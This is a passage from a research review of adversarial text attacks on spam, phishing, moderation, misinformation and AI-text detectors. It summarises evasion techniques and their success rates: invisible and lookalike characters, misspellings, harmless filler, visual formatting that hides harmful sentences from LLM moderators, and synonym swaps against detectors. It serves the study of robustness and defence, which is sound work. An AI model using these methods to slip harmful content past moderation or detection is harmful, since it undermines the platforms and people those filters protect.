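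The 2018 claim that nobody needs indistinguishable changes rests on a search that found no examples, which is weaker than a proof. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) share the aims of Gilmer and colleagues but point out that their paper deals mostly with image models and predates much of the commercial use of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues also accept some limits on the attacker. They exempt an earlier study of spam that capped the number of changes, because it gave a realistic reason for the cap.

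### Who reads the result?

The five levels differ largely in what a human observer would object to. For text, that depends on who reads the result and what they want.

Some attackers want people to see their content and only need to get it past the software. People who watch an illegal stream of a boxing match will put up with heavy cropping, or with a camera pointed at a television, because they get the match for free. Similarly, spammers have long misspelled the words that filters look for. Gilmer and colleagues cite a filter designed by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as good practice because it responded to this observed behavior. Recipients can see the misspellings, but spammers hope some of them will buy anyway.

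Someone sending abuse needs even an unwilling reader to understand it, since abuse that the target can't make out does little harm. Coded slang replaces a word with one that no ordinary dictionary lists as a synonym, as when social media users write "unalive" for "kill". Regular readers understand it because they know the convention, and it doesn't matter that it looks odd to everyone else.

A phishing victim, by contrast, has to believe that a message or web page is genuine. Apruzzese and colleagues found phishing pages that imitated well-known companies with a blurred, cropped or missing logo. A victim may remember the company's real login page, and a bad enough imitation will put them off, but they never see the attacker's earlier draft that the detector would have caught. A synonym-swap test measures closeness to that draft. Similarly, a shopper sees only the fake review that got through,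 and a professional fake reviewer can replace a rejected draft with one that shares hardly any words with it.

Sometimes nobody reads the result. In the best-documented example, malware, developers only need the program to keep working, and Gilmer and colleagues note that the more sophisticated developers already produce viruses that look different from copy to copy. The same applies to text when only a program marks an essay or reviews a paper. The odd word "paragon" in one of the papers that Lin and colleagues altered would not count against the paper if a language model were the only reviewer.

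None of these readers compares two versions. A possible exception is a teacher who suspects plagiarism and finds the source, but that teacher will recognise the copying however good the synonyms are. The plagiarist wants the new text to look less like the original, which is the opposite of what an imperceptibility constraint requires.

### What evaders have been seen to do

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected altered spellings that people had written online. They searched more than 18 million texts from sources likely to contain offensive language, including comments on Reddit, Twitter and news sites, and grouped words that sound alike but have different spellings, such as "republican" and "republikan". This gave them more than 600,000 variants. People put capitals inside words ("democRATs"), split them with hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and repeat letters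 ("diiirty"), all of which readers notice immediately.

The researchers also checked whether the misspellings that attack programs produce occur in real comments. They generated every variant that each program could make from lists of offensive words, then counted how many appeared in 34 million news comments or had been used by at least 50 different Reddit users. TextBugger imitates typing errors, VIPER and DeepWordBug rely on accented letters and lookalike characters, and the researchers' own program, ANTHRO, uses the spellings they collected.

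| Program | Variants in use on Reddit (five offensive words) | Variants found in news comments (over 3,000 offensive words) |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO's high figures are close to guaranteed, because it gets its spellings from online comments. The Reddit figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug rest on only 31 variants each. TextBugger's 7.1% looks worse than it is, since the program generated about 152,000 variants for the news comparison and around 11,000 of them turned up. The most informative result is that commenters hardly ever used accents and lookalike characters, which attack researchers used a great deal.

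The comparison covers only changed spellings, so it doesn't show how often evaders use synonyms. Also, not every odd spelling is an attempt at evasion. Somebody who writes "democRATs" probably wants to insult Democrats. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of such spellings, defines them without requiring that they fool a model. The 600,000 variants are therefore evidence of how people alter words in public and tolerate altered words, but only some are likely to be attacks.

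These spellings help an evader much more if the evader can search for the best ones. Le and colleagues tested Perspective API, a service that many publishers use to detect toxic comments. When they replaced between a quarter and a half of the words in each sentence with random human-written variants, its precision fell from 0.95 to between 0.90 and 0.82. When a program chose the most damaging spellings from both the human variants and TextBugger's, precision fell to 0.12. An ordinary user who guesses at a few misspellings is much closer to the case of random substitution.

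Phishing gives better evidence of deliberate evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial detector that judges pictures of web pages. In July 2022 it had flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. On 25 pages the attacker had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 the logo was blurry, and on 20 the attacker had cropped the logo or other parts of the page. Sixteen pages left out the company's name, and 13 had no logo. Many pages combined several tactics. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and nothing about them suggests that the attackers calculated a minimal change.

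But this sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless never reached the analysts. The researchers also chose their 100 candidates by looking at screenshots, which is likely to miss changes too small to see. They concede that they can't rule out sophisticated methods and would have to ask the attackers to be sure. So crude, visible tactics are common and work often enough to be worth using, but invisible ones could be more common than the sample suggests.

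Other attempts to find sophisticated attackers have found few. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real attacks, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, a real attacker would have achieved nothing. In others, academics had attacked a live system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using a model's internals to evade network security systems, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new observations.

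The most likely explanation is that attackers can succeed with less effort. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asks why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many ordinary attacks already get past its defences. Attackers may likewise see little reason to use adversarial examples when ordinary attacks work.

The systems also make a careful word-by-word search difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's spam defences, which check first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and finally at the level of content. Synonyms would help with the content layer at most. The automation check blocks attackers who query the system repeatedly over a short time, as TextFooler does. Blocked spammers typically can't tell which layer stopped them,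 so they may learn nothing about the wording from a rejected post.

### Changes that nobody can see

Some changes to text really are invisible. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that take up no space on the screen and letters from different alphabets that look the same, so two messages can look identical to a reader but differ to a computer. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes how Boucher and colleagues used this to write sentences that look unchanged to readers but fool text classifiers, which could help someone hide documents or avoid moderation. Language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. An unexpected character turns a familiar word into an unknown piece, or into several wrong ones, so the model can no longer recognise it. When *Fact-Saboteurs* tried this kind of attack on an automatic fact-checker, the attack often hid the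 words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs.

Criminals have used invisible characters. In late 2018, the security team Avanan discovered a phishing campaign against Office 365 users (*Fall of Giants*, 2021). The attackers had put zero-width characters inside malicious links, and Microsoft's detection missed them. In tests reported in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), both invisible and lookalike characters arrived intact over SMS and its newer successor, RCS, and looked identical on Android phones and iPhones. The Office 365 campaign is better evidence that attackers use such changes, although it altered links rather than the wording of the emails.

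Apruzzese and colleagues report on a 2021 phishing contest in which contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners needed only 320 queries but took 42 days, while a single contestant who came third used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The successful teams that published their methods relied heavily on their knowledge of web pages. An attacker who can edit a page's code can change many things that visitors never see, but a plain sentence leaves much less room for hidden changes.

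A computer can easily undo some changes that people don't notice. In tests by Le and colleagues, DeepWordBug, which uses lookalike characters, succeeded against a BERT classifier on 50% to 68% of texts, depending on the dataset. After a program replaced the lookalikes and removed accents, it succeeded on only 1% to 6%. The human-written spellings, which any reader can see, succeeded on 71% to 82% of texts before this cleaning and 73% to 77% after it. Spellings such as "diiirty" use only ordinary letters, so the program had no unusual characters to replace. Adding a spelling corrector reduced their success rate only to 60% to 65%.

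VIPER succeeded on at least 99% of texts against RoBERTa, a model related to BERT that keeps accents. Removing the accents cut that to between 5% and 17%. The accents are visible, but *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), which introduced VIPER, reported that they affect people only mildly or not at all. A defender can't delete every unusual character, since some emoji and writing systems depend on zero-width ones, but a mail filter for English text can delete many of them.

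Invisible characters are the best example of a real attacker making a change that nobody notices. But they involve no synonyms, and defending against them mostly means cleaning the text before classifying it. A classifier that is robust to every synonym swap could still fail on a word with an invisible character in the middle.

### The case for stealth

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) disagree with Gilmer and colleagues. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, they call imperceptibility "essential for practical attackers" because, they argue, clumsy substitutions would struggle to get past automatic detectors of abnormal input, let alone a human judge. Earlier attacks searched only for a text that fools the model, so they often changed more words than necessary or chose poor replacements.

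The HydraText attack tries to make the model err while changing as few words as possible and keeping the sentence's vector close to the original's. On film-review sentences, it fooled BERT 86.1% of the time and changed 10.8% of the words, compared with 78.6% and 14.7% for TextFooler in the same tests. It can also work when the attacker sees only the model's decisions.

Five volunteers then read altered film reviews, labelled the sentiment of each, and rated how human it looked from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written). They gave 77.8% of HydraText's texts the same sentiment as the original, compared with 66.7% and 63.0% for the best two rival attacks. HydraText's texts averaged 3.59 for looking human, against 3.18 and 2.96 for the rivals. HydraText did better, but 3.59 lies between "not sure" and "more like human-written", and the volunteers gave more than a fifth of its texts a different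 sentiment from the original. A panel of five is also very small.

The rating measures whether a text is unsuspicious, which is what an attacker would want when facing the observers Liu and colleagues describe. A program that flags strange input, or a moderator who reads a post, has no original to compare it with. A new message in natural English would pass both at least as easily as a careful rewording. So Liu and colleagues' argument supports making text look natural, but gives no particular reason to keep it close to an earlier version.

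An attacker who sends thousands of messages does need to avoid a recognisable pattern, because a defender can train an automatic detector to spot it. TextFooler, for example, tends to insert rare words, which a detector can learn to treat as a warning sign. Gilmer and colleagues make a related argument about attacks that go on for months. If the attacker keeps using the same method, the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Berlin says that calculating an adversarial example takes few resources, and that building a tool whose attacks are varied and carry "no obvious watermarks" takes more. But keeping each message close to its own original doesn't prevent a recognisable pattern across messages.

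Whether attackers need to hide their changes from human judges depends on what the text is for. A moderator who reads a scam or a death threat will remove it for its content, even if the wording has been disguised. Subtle changes help with text that looks legitimate to a human reader, such as a fake review or a false news story written in a neutral style. Liu and colleagues instead give as their motivation spam padded with words from legitimate mail and malware with altered bytes, neither of which requires anyone to overlook a changed word.

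HydraText also needed an average of 3,804 queries per text against BERT on news items with decision-only access. An attacker who can send only a handful of messages may do better with an obvious change that works the first time than a subtle one that takes thousands of attempts.

### Counting an attack only if people see the harm

If the sender wants to be understood, a test should check whether readers still recognise the message, which is nearly the opposite of checking whether they notice a change. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on content moderation in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*. They hid short harmful sentences inside harmless text and used visible formatting to make them stand out. The attack succeeds if a moderation system passes the text and people still recognise the harmful content. Moderation systems mostly process text as a sequence of word pieces,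 so they lose much of the information that formatting gives human readers.

The researchers first asked 120 people to compare formats and judge which made the harmful content easier to recognise. Another 250 people read texts in the 21 best formats and typed out any harmful words they found, so the researchers could check that they had recognised the content. The researchers then tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services and large language models, on ten formats that at least 80% of participants could read correctly. With at most three attempts per text, the attack kept recognition above 86% and cut detection to below 1%.

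A single attempt worked less consistently across systems. With the format that had the highest recognition rate, 92%, several systems detected nothing, but Microsoft's Azure service caught between 12% and 17% of the texts, depending on the type of harm, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught between 7% and 12%. Both had detected most of the same kinds of content in plain form, and Gemini had caught at least 92% in every category.

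Yang and colleagues also ran older attacks on the same systems. A version of TextFooler got 32.8% of harmful texts past Perspective API and 10.0% past GPT-4o. Some of that isn't due to the attack, because Perspective API missed between 6% and 38% of the unaltered harmful sentences, depending on the category, and GPT-4o missed up to 11%. Their table also lists this version of TextFooler as using lookalike characters, so it isn't a clean test of synonyms. The formatting attack still worked far better, at least against moderation systems that don't view the page as a person does.

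Formatting explains only part of the effect. Mixing the harmful words into harmless text, with no visual cue, evaded Perspective API about 70% of the time, and the most readable format raised this to 99%. A long review full of praise seems to dilute the signs of abuse that the classifier relies on. The visual cues then draw the reader's attention back to the hidden message, which attacks in synonym-swap tests never have to do.

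The 86% is probably higher than an attacker could expect on a real platform, because participants knew that the study involved harmful language and the questions told them to look for it. To check whether this made people see harm everywhere, the researchers gave 247 participants only harmless texts, and the false alarm rate was about 3%. So participants weren't simply guessing, but they were still reading more carefully than somebody scrolling past a hotel review on a phone. Yang and colleagues accept this and treat their figures as a worst case, in which readers are alert. A careless reader may miss the message altogether, in which case the attacker gains nothing by evading the filter.

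## How do synonym-swap attacks perform on the tasks attackers care about?

Most of the tests described so far use film and business reviews, although few people need to get a film review past a classifier. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) listed the datasets used in eleven papers on text attacks. All eleven papers used sentiment analysis, and only three included fake news or hate speech. Chen and colleagues then ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and other published attacks on ten datasets closer to real misuse, and compared them with a crude attack of their own.

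### Four uses of adversarial text

Chen and colleagues blame the choice of datasets on researchers confusing the different uses of adversarial text. In security research, it shows what an attacker could do to a deployed system, while in evaluation it measures how well a model handles the varied ways people write. It can also help explain what a model's decisions depend on, and it can serve as extra training data (augmentation). These uses need different rules. Tight limits on changes make sense for augmentation, because altered training texts should read well and stay close to the originals, but someone sending abuse has no such reason to limit their changes.

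The purposes also require different levels of access. Developers who evaluate or improve their own model can inspect its internals, while an outsider normally sees only whether a message got through. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks like TextFooler, which need confidence scores but not the model's internals, suit neither case very well.

They make four objections to the usual security test:

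- It lets the attacker see confidence scores or internals, when a real hate-speech filter reveals only its decision.
- It limits how far the text may change, although the sender only needs the message to get through and stay offensive.
- It allows hundreds of queries per text.
- It assumes an attacker with a synonym database or a second language model, when anybody can be an attacker.

They therefore rank the attacker's goals. Fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries come first, followed by small changes, fluency and good grammar. They still consider the second group useful, since spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally. The ranking implies that when goals conflict, an attacker will give up good grammar before the threat or the sales pitch.

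The harmful meaning of a text depends on the task. In spam it is the unwanted offer, in a leaked email it is the secret, and in abuse it is the insult. An attacker can change everything else. A synonym-swap test instead tries to preserve the whole sentence, and protects incidental words like "the" as much as the words that make it harmful.

### Ten datasets and a simple attack

Advbench, a collection from Chen and colleagues, has two datasets each for misinformation, disinformation, toxic language, spam and sensitive information. (A later, unrelated set of harmful requests for chat models has the same name.) Chen and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on each dataset, and these classifiers labelled between 92.1% and 99.7% of the unaltered test texts correctly. The attacks had access only to the labels the classifiers predicted.

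Chen and colleagues' own attack, ROCKET, misspells or breaks up words and surrounds the message with harmless filler. Both changes are plain to any reader. ROCKET chooses words at random, so it needs no scores, synonym lists or language model. They took ROCKET's rules from examples on social media, practitioners' experience, earlier papers, reports on attack competitions and their own intuition. The social media examples they print are five Chinese posts, three with altered characters and two with irrelevant words added.

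The table gives success rates for four of the attacks. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, was run at two strengths, and the table reports results for the stronger one.

| Task | Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN (unreliable news) | 0.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Misinformation | SATNews (satire) | 2.9% | 30.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
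| Disinformation | Amazon-LB (unverified reviews) | 9.0% | 43.0% | 12.4% | 38.7% |
| Disinformation | CGFake (machine-written reviews) | 18.2% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 97.2% |
| Toxic language | HSOL (tweets) | 10.4% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| Toxic language | Jigsaw2018 (Wikipedia comments) | 12.5% | 40.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Spam | Enron | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
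| Sensitive information | EDENCE (company emails) | 23.9% | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| Sensitive information | FAS (company emails) | 17.4% | 92.4% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

TextFooler flipped about nine in ten predictions on reviews in 2020, but its success rate stays below 24% on all of these datasets. BERT-Attack does much better and has the highest rate on five datasets, compared with four for ROCKET and one for DeepWordBug. On success rate alone, ROCKET doesn't beat the best word-swap attack.

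ROCKET does better on the other two first-priority goals. BERT-Attack needed roughly 6 to 70 times as many queries, depending on the dataset. On LUN, it averaged 3,967 queries per text and ROCKET averaged 300. To check whether the harmful meaning survived, three people compared original and altered texts, 100 pairs for each attack and task. They scored each pair 2 if the harmful meaning was intact, 1 if it was ambiguous and 0 if it was gone. The next table shows the average scores for toxic language beside the results on HSOL. SememePSO is another word-swap attack that searches many combinations of substitutes at once.

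| Attack | Success on HSOL | Average queries on HSOL | Harmful meaning kept, toxic task (0–2) | Successful texts caught by a defence, HSOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 86.0% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 | 89.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 33.5% |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 | 83.2% |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 | 12.5% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 1.4% |
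| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack's score of 0.35 means that most of its successful texts were no longer clearly abusive, so a filter that let them through was often correct. The other word-swap attacks also score below 1, including TextFooler, even though readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues still recognised the sentiment of about 86% of its altered reviews. The tasks differ because a review usually has several words that reveal its sentiment, while the tweets in HSOL average 14 words and the abuse may lie in one or two of them, which are the words the attack most needs to replace. In an example from Chen and colleagues, PWWS turned a swear word into "bally" and "toaster" into "wassailer".

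The raters found much less damage on the disinformation task. TextFooler scored 1.71, close to ROCKET's 1.78, and DeepWordBug got the full 2.00 at both strengths. Those scores are hard to interpret. A fake review is harmful because its writer is lying about a purchase, and a reader can't see that in the text. Chen and colleagues didn't collect ratings for misinformation, spam or sensitive information, so BERT-Attack's 92.4% on FAS comes without any check that the secret survived the swaps.

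### How fair is the comparison?

Chen and colleagues ran all five published attacks without the confidence scores they rely on, which left TextFooler with almost nothing to rank words by. Its 10.4% on HSOL reflects that loss at least as much as any weakness of synonyms. Word-swap attacks for decision-only access already existed, and the eleven papers Chen and colleagues surveyed include one on such an attack, by Maheshwary and colleagues (2021), but they left it out of the comparison. The result does show that the attacks most researchers use for testing would work poorly against a filter that returns only its decisions.

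ROCKET's changes are also stranger than the phrase "real-world attack" suggests. On HSOL, its altered tweets differed from the originals by an average of 1,083 characters. Going by the settings in the appendix, about 1,080 of those were filler, a single friendly word repeated at the end of each tweet. The filler was roughly thirteen times as long as the average tweet in the dataset. An ordinary Twitter post could hold 280 characters, so none of these texts would have fit in one.

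The filler probably also explains an odd fluency result. Chen and colleagues measured fluency by how predictable each text was to a language model, and ROCKET's tweets scored as far more fluent than the originals, even though they contained an average of 45 more grammar errors. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because language models had seen a lot of informal writing. A simpler explanation is that a word becomes very easy to predict after it has been repeated many times.

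Chen and colleagues don't report how often the filler alone was enough. If it accounted for most of the successful attacks, the result for toxic language mainly shows the effect of diluting abuse with harmless text, which Yang and colleagues later found effective against Perspective API. A platform could partly counter dilution by scoring each sentence separately or removing repetitions, but neither would help against misspellings.

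The defence that Chen and colleagues tested didn't suit ROCKET either. Mozes and colleagues (2021) designed it to replace rare words with common ones that fit. It works well against TextFooler, which often swaps in rare words. It caught 86.0% of TextFooler's successful tweets and restored the correct label for 85.0%, but for ROCKET it caught 30.0% and restored 12.7%. BERT-Attack did about as well as ROCKET against this defence on both toxic datasets, although Chen and colleagues write that DeepWordBug and ROCKET "consistently outperform" the word-swap attacks. On the machine-written reviews, the defence caught less than 14% of the successful texts from any attack. Chen and colleagues didn't test a spelling corrector, the obvious defence against misspellings, though correctors had only a modest effect on human-written misspellings in tests by Le and colleagues.

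The attacks rarely succeeded on spam, with top success rates of 6.5% on Enron, for ROCKET, and 2.2% on SpamAssassin, for BERT-Attack. Chen and colleagues point to decision-only access and the distinct features of these datasets, on which BERT was more than 99% accurate, as reasons. The Enron set, from 2006, takes its legitimate mail from Enron employees' inboxes and its spam from separate collections, so a classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart. Spammers today face different filters, and these low success rates don't show that current filters are hard to fool.

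Other datasets also don't closely match what real attackers write. The satire in SATNews comes from websites that openly say they publish satire. Amazon-LB uses unverified reviews as a stand-in for fake ones, although people who bought a product elsewhere may review it honestly. For HSOL, Chen and colleagues merged hate speech with merely offensive tweets, so some tweets labelled as hate speech contain only ordinary swearing. These datasets are still better than film reviews, because someone could plausibly want to get some of their texts past a filter.

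The study tests only one kind of victim model, a limitation Chen and colleagues attribute to scarce computing resources. They also chose ROCKET's rules and tuned its settings for each task based on how well the attack performed, while DeepWordBug was the only rival run at more than one setting. The results therefore suggest that an attacker with no expertise can do about as well as published word-swap attacks with a fraction of the queries, and can preserve the message far better when the text is abusive. They don't show that misspellings work better than synonyms in general.

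### Who took up the benchmark

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses four of the five tasks, leaving out misinformation. Its attacker has less access than Chen and colleagues' attacker, submitting each text once and seeing nothing from the target, not even its decisions.

Na and colleagues first train a stand-in classifier for the same task on a different dataset, for example on Enron when the target was trained on SpamAssassin. They keep the first half of the original text and have GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, write a new second half. The stand-in steers GPT-2 towards words that should produce the wrong label. When limited to ten queries per text, the published attacks TextFooler and PWWS succeeded on 0.2% of HSOL tweets and on no texts in the other seven datasets. Na and colleagues' attack succeeded on 54.6% of texts in EDENCE and 43.3% in FAS, but only 5.1% in SpamAssassin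 and 0.7% in Enron.

TextFooler's failure was predictable, because ten queries are too few for it to finish ranking the words in an average tweet. The zeros therefore leave open how much a good synonym could achieve in ten attempts.

Rewriting half of a text can also change its meaning. Four people rated how well 50 altered texts from FAS kept the original meaning, and the average was 3.84 out of 5. They labelled 82% of the altered texts correctly, against 84% of the originals. So the altered texts mostly still looked sensitive, but they may not have contained the original secret. If the figure somebody wants to leak is in the second half of the email, GPT-2 has probably replaced it with an invented one.

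Na and colleagues adopted Chen and colleagues' datasets and their concern about queries, but didn't use ROCKET as a baseline. They judged quality mainly by similarity to the original, fluency and grammar, most of which Chen and colleagues had made secondary.

### Misinformation and hate speech since 2022

The near-zero rates on news in Advbench depend heavily on the set-up. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), BERT-Attack fooled an older type of neural network on between 79% and 98% of texts across four misinformation tasks, including rumours and one-sided news. On rumours, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, but the altered texts scored only 0.41 out of 1 for how much meaning they kept, which lowers the attack's combined score to 0.29.

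Word-by-word attacks do worse than rephrasing when queries are limited. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), an attack that used language models to rephrase text beat word-by-word attacks at 10 to 100 queries per text, a range the paper gives as typical of daily limits on social media. A word-by-word attack designed for unlimited queries needed about 250 to pull ahead. When human judges had a preference, they chose the rephrased text as better at keeping the meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task.

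Detectors that look up evidence for a claim resist word swaps even better, because the claim's wording matters less to them. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) tests four conventional attacks on four such systems, along with a new attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a claim based on earlier attempts. On the weakest system, ClaimBuster, the best conventional attack succeeded 26.56% of the time and the rewriting attack 97.02%. On the system built on the search service Perplexity, the figures were 1.16% and 19.95%.

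Hate speech is the main exception to this pattern. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which attackers altered hateful texts written by language models to evade detection. It tested Perspective API, OpenAI's current moderation model and TweetHate, an open classifier. Word-level attacks had the highest success rates against all three. TextFooler got 91.7% of texts past Perspective API with an average of 429 queries, and 96.5% past OpenAI's model with 296. Becker and colleagues found OpenAI's newer model only slightly more robust than the one it replaced.

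These results differ from those of Chen and colleagues partly because the attacker could see confidence scores. That is plausible for these services, since Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service return scores to their users, and Becker and colleagues got their access keys for free. Someone who knows that a forum relies on one of them could test wordings in private and post only the version that works. At the limit of 60 requests a minute that Becker and colleagues observed for Perspective API, 429 queries take about seven minutes. This weakens the objection that real attackers never see scores, though access to a public service doesn't help against a platform with its own model.

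Becker and colleagues' findings on meaning also conflict with the judgments of Chen and colleagues' raters. TextFooler generally kept the hatefulness of a text best, while paraphrasing by a language model kept it worst. Of ten paraphrases they read for Perspective API, five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful. Length may explain the difference. The generated texts average about 50 words or more, so one can lose several abusive words and still be clearly hateful, unlike a 14-word tweet.

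Becker and colleagues' test sets have only 120 texts each, and success rates depend on which texts are chosen. The original study's sample included some that barely counted as hate even before the attack. On a new random sample, success rates against TweetHate and the OpenAI model were about six percentage points lower on average. Word swaps are still a serious threat to these detectors if the attacker can see scores and send hundreds of queries.

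### Honest text altered in the same way

A filter could stop every attack in this literature by blocking any text that looks odd, but it would also block honest people who make typos or paste text from elsewhere. The attack success rate doesn't measure these mistaken blocks because it counts only the harmful texts that get through.

*TaeBench* (2024), a collection of altered toxic texts screened for quality, also includes harmless altered texts. Adding altered examples to one small model's training data reduced the share of toxic texts it missed to 12.66%. After further training with more harmless examples, that model still wrongly flagged 53.02% of the harmless altered texts. A second model, built specifically to detect toxic comments, flagged only 3.97%.

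Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, make the same point about detectors, programs that try to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They tested nine detectors on two collections of human and machine writing. Earlier studies usually altered only the machine texts and compared them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi altered both, arguing that grammar checkers and formatting change honest writing all the time. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts, and kept that threshold fixed for the altered texts.

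Shill and Nandi also measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One detector, which flags text that is predictable to a language model, scored 0.752 on clean text. Invisible characters made all text look machine-written to this detector, so inserting them only in the machine texts raised its score to 0.996, while inserting them in both groups lowered it to 0.576. At its fixed threshold, it flagged 98% of the altered human texts, and on the second collection it flagged all 1,440.

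Of 162 combinations of detector and attack, 39 appeared to improve detection when only the machine texts were altered, but none improved it significantly when the human texts were altered too. Cleaning the text first removed most of the problems caused by invisible characters. It restored 97% of the documents exactly and brought one detector's false alarm rate back to about 1%.

Shill and Nandi tested detectors on texts in which a program had replaced a median of 21% of the words with synonyms. The swaps were the same for every detector, so the attack needed no queries. At the fixed threshold, Binoculars, a widely used detector that compares the predictions of two language models, caught 74% of the unaltered machine texts and 30% of the altered ones. Language models favour likely words, so swapping in less likely synonyms makes their text look more human. The swaps also made human texts look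 more human, so they hardly ever caused detectors of this kind to flag human writing as machine-written. Detection rates fell much less for two detectors trained on examples of human and machine writing, but these had caught only about a quarter of the unaltered machine texts. No cleaning step can reverse the swaps, because the altered text contains no record of the original words.

Altering both the human and machine texts makes synonym swaps look less harmful too. Binoculars scored 0.85 on clean text, 0.67 with synonyms in the machine texts only, and 0.80 with synonyms in both. For this attack, 0.67 is probably closer to practice, because honest writers run grammar checkers and unknowingly paste invisible characters, but few replace a fifth of their words with synonyms. Evaluations should alter human texts only in ways that honest writers alter their own.

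*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) reports much the same weakness. Its detector shuffles a text and measures how much less predictable the text becomes. Of eleven kinds of alteration, synonym substitution evaded detection most often, and the detector missed 31.6% of the altered machine-written texts. Two popular detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, missed 70.3% and 73.4%.

AI-text detection fits the assumptions of a synonym-swap test better than the other tasks do. A student who hands in a chatbot-written essay has a finished text, wants to keep its meaning, and needs the teacher to notice nothing odd. Earlier results in Advbench hinted at this fit, with PWWS reaching 69.0% on machine-written reviews but only 9.9% on tweets. The main doubt is whether the altered text still reads well. Shill and Nandi report a sentence similarity of 0.92 between the original and altered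 texts, but Chiang and Lee found that such scores stay high even when the replacement words are bad, and nobody asked readers whether an essay with a fifth of its words replaced still looks normal.

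## Why fix a set of allowed changes at all?

Researchers can prove or disprove a claim of robustness only if someone has written down which changes count. This is true however real attackers behave. A student with a chatbot-written essay comes close to the attacker that a synonym-swap test assumes, but most spammers, phishers and abusers don't.

### Claims that an experiment can contradict

Suppose a company says that its spam filter is robust to rewording, and a critic gets a reworded message through. The company replies that the critic changed the message too much. Without a rule about how much change is allowed, they can't settle the dispute. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could contradict it. A claim of robustness without a threat model that limits the changes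 is often unfalsifiable, or else any attack refutes it, since an attacker without limits can replace the whole message. If developers promise safety only against changes up to a certain size, a bigger change that fools the model is still worth publishing, but it doesn't break the defence.

Stated rules have helped researchers refute many claims of robustness, mostly about image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences presented at one machine-learning conference in 2018. Nine of them came without a proof and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The researchers cut six of the nine to about 0% accuracy and partly broke a seventh. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen more, although the developers had already tried adaptive attacks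 on their own defences.

A text classifier's developers could make a claim that is just as easy to check: this model labels 80% of film reviews correctly whatever the attacker does, provided that every replacement comes from a published synonym list. The claim concerns the worst case, which Carlini and colleagues define with a formula. For a perturbation set $S(x)$ it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y)\right],$$

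where $x$ is a text, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model, and $L$ a number that measures the error. The maximum picks the most damaging allowed version of each text, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over texts. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of texts that some allowed change can break, and the rest is robust accuracy. Without a limit on $S(x)$ the formula is useless. The maximum would be 1 even for a perfect classifier, because the set would include texts that really deserve another label.

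Random testing can't replace a search for the worst case among the allowed changes. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but someone deliberately searching for one may find it.

### Writing the set down

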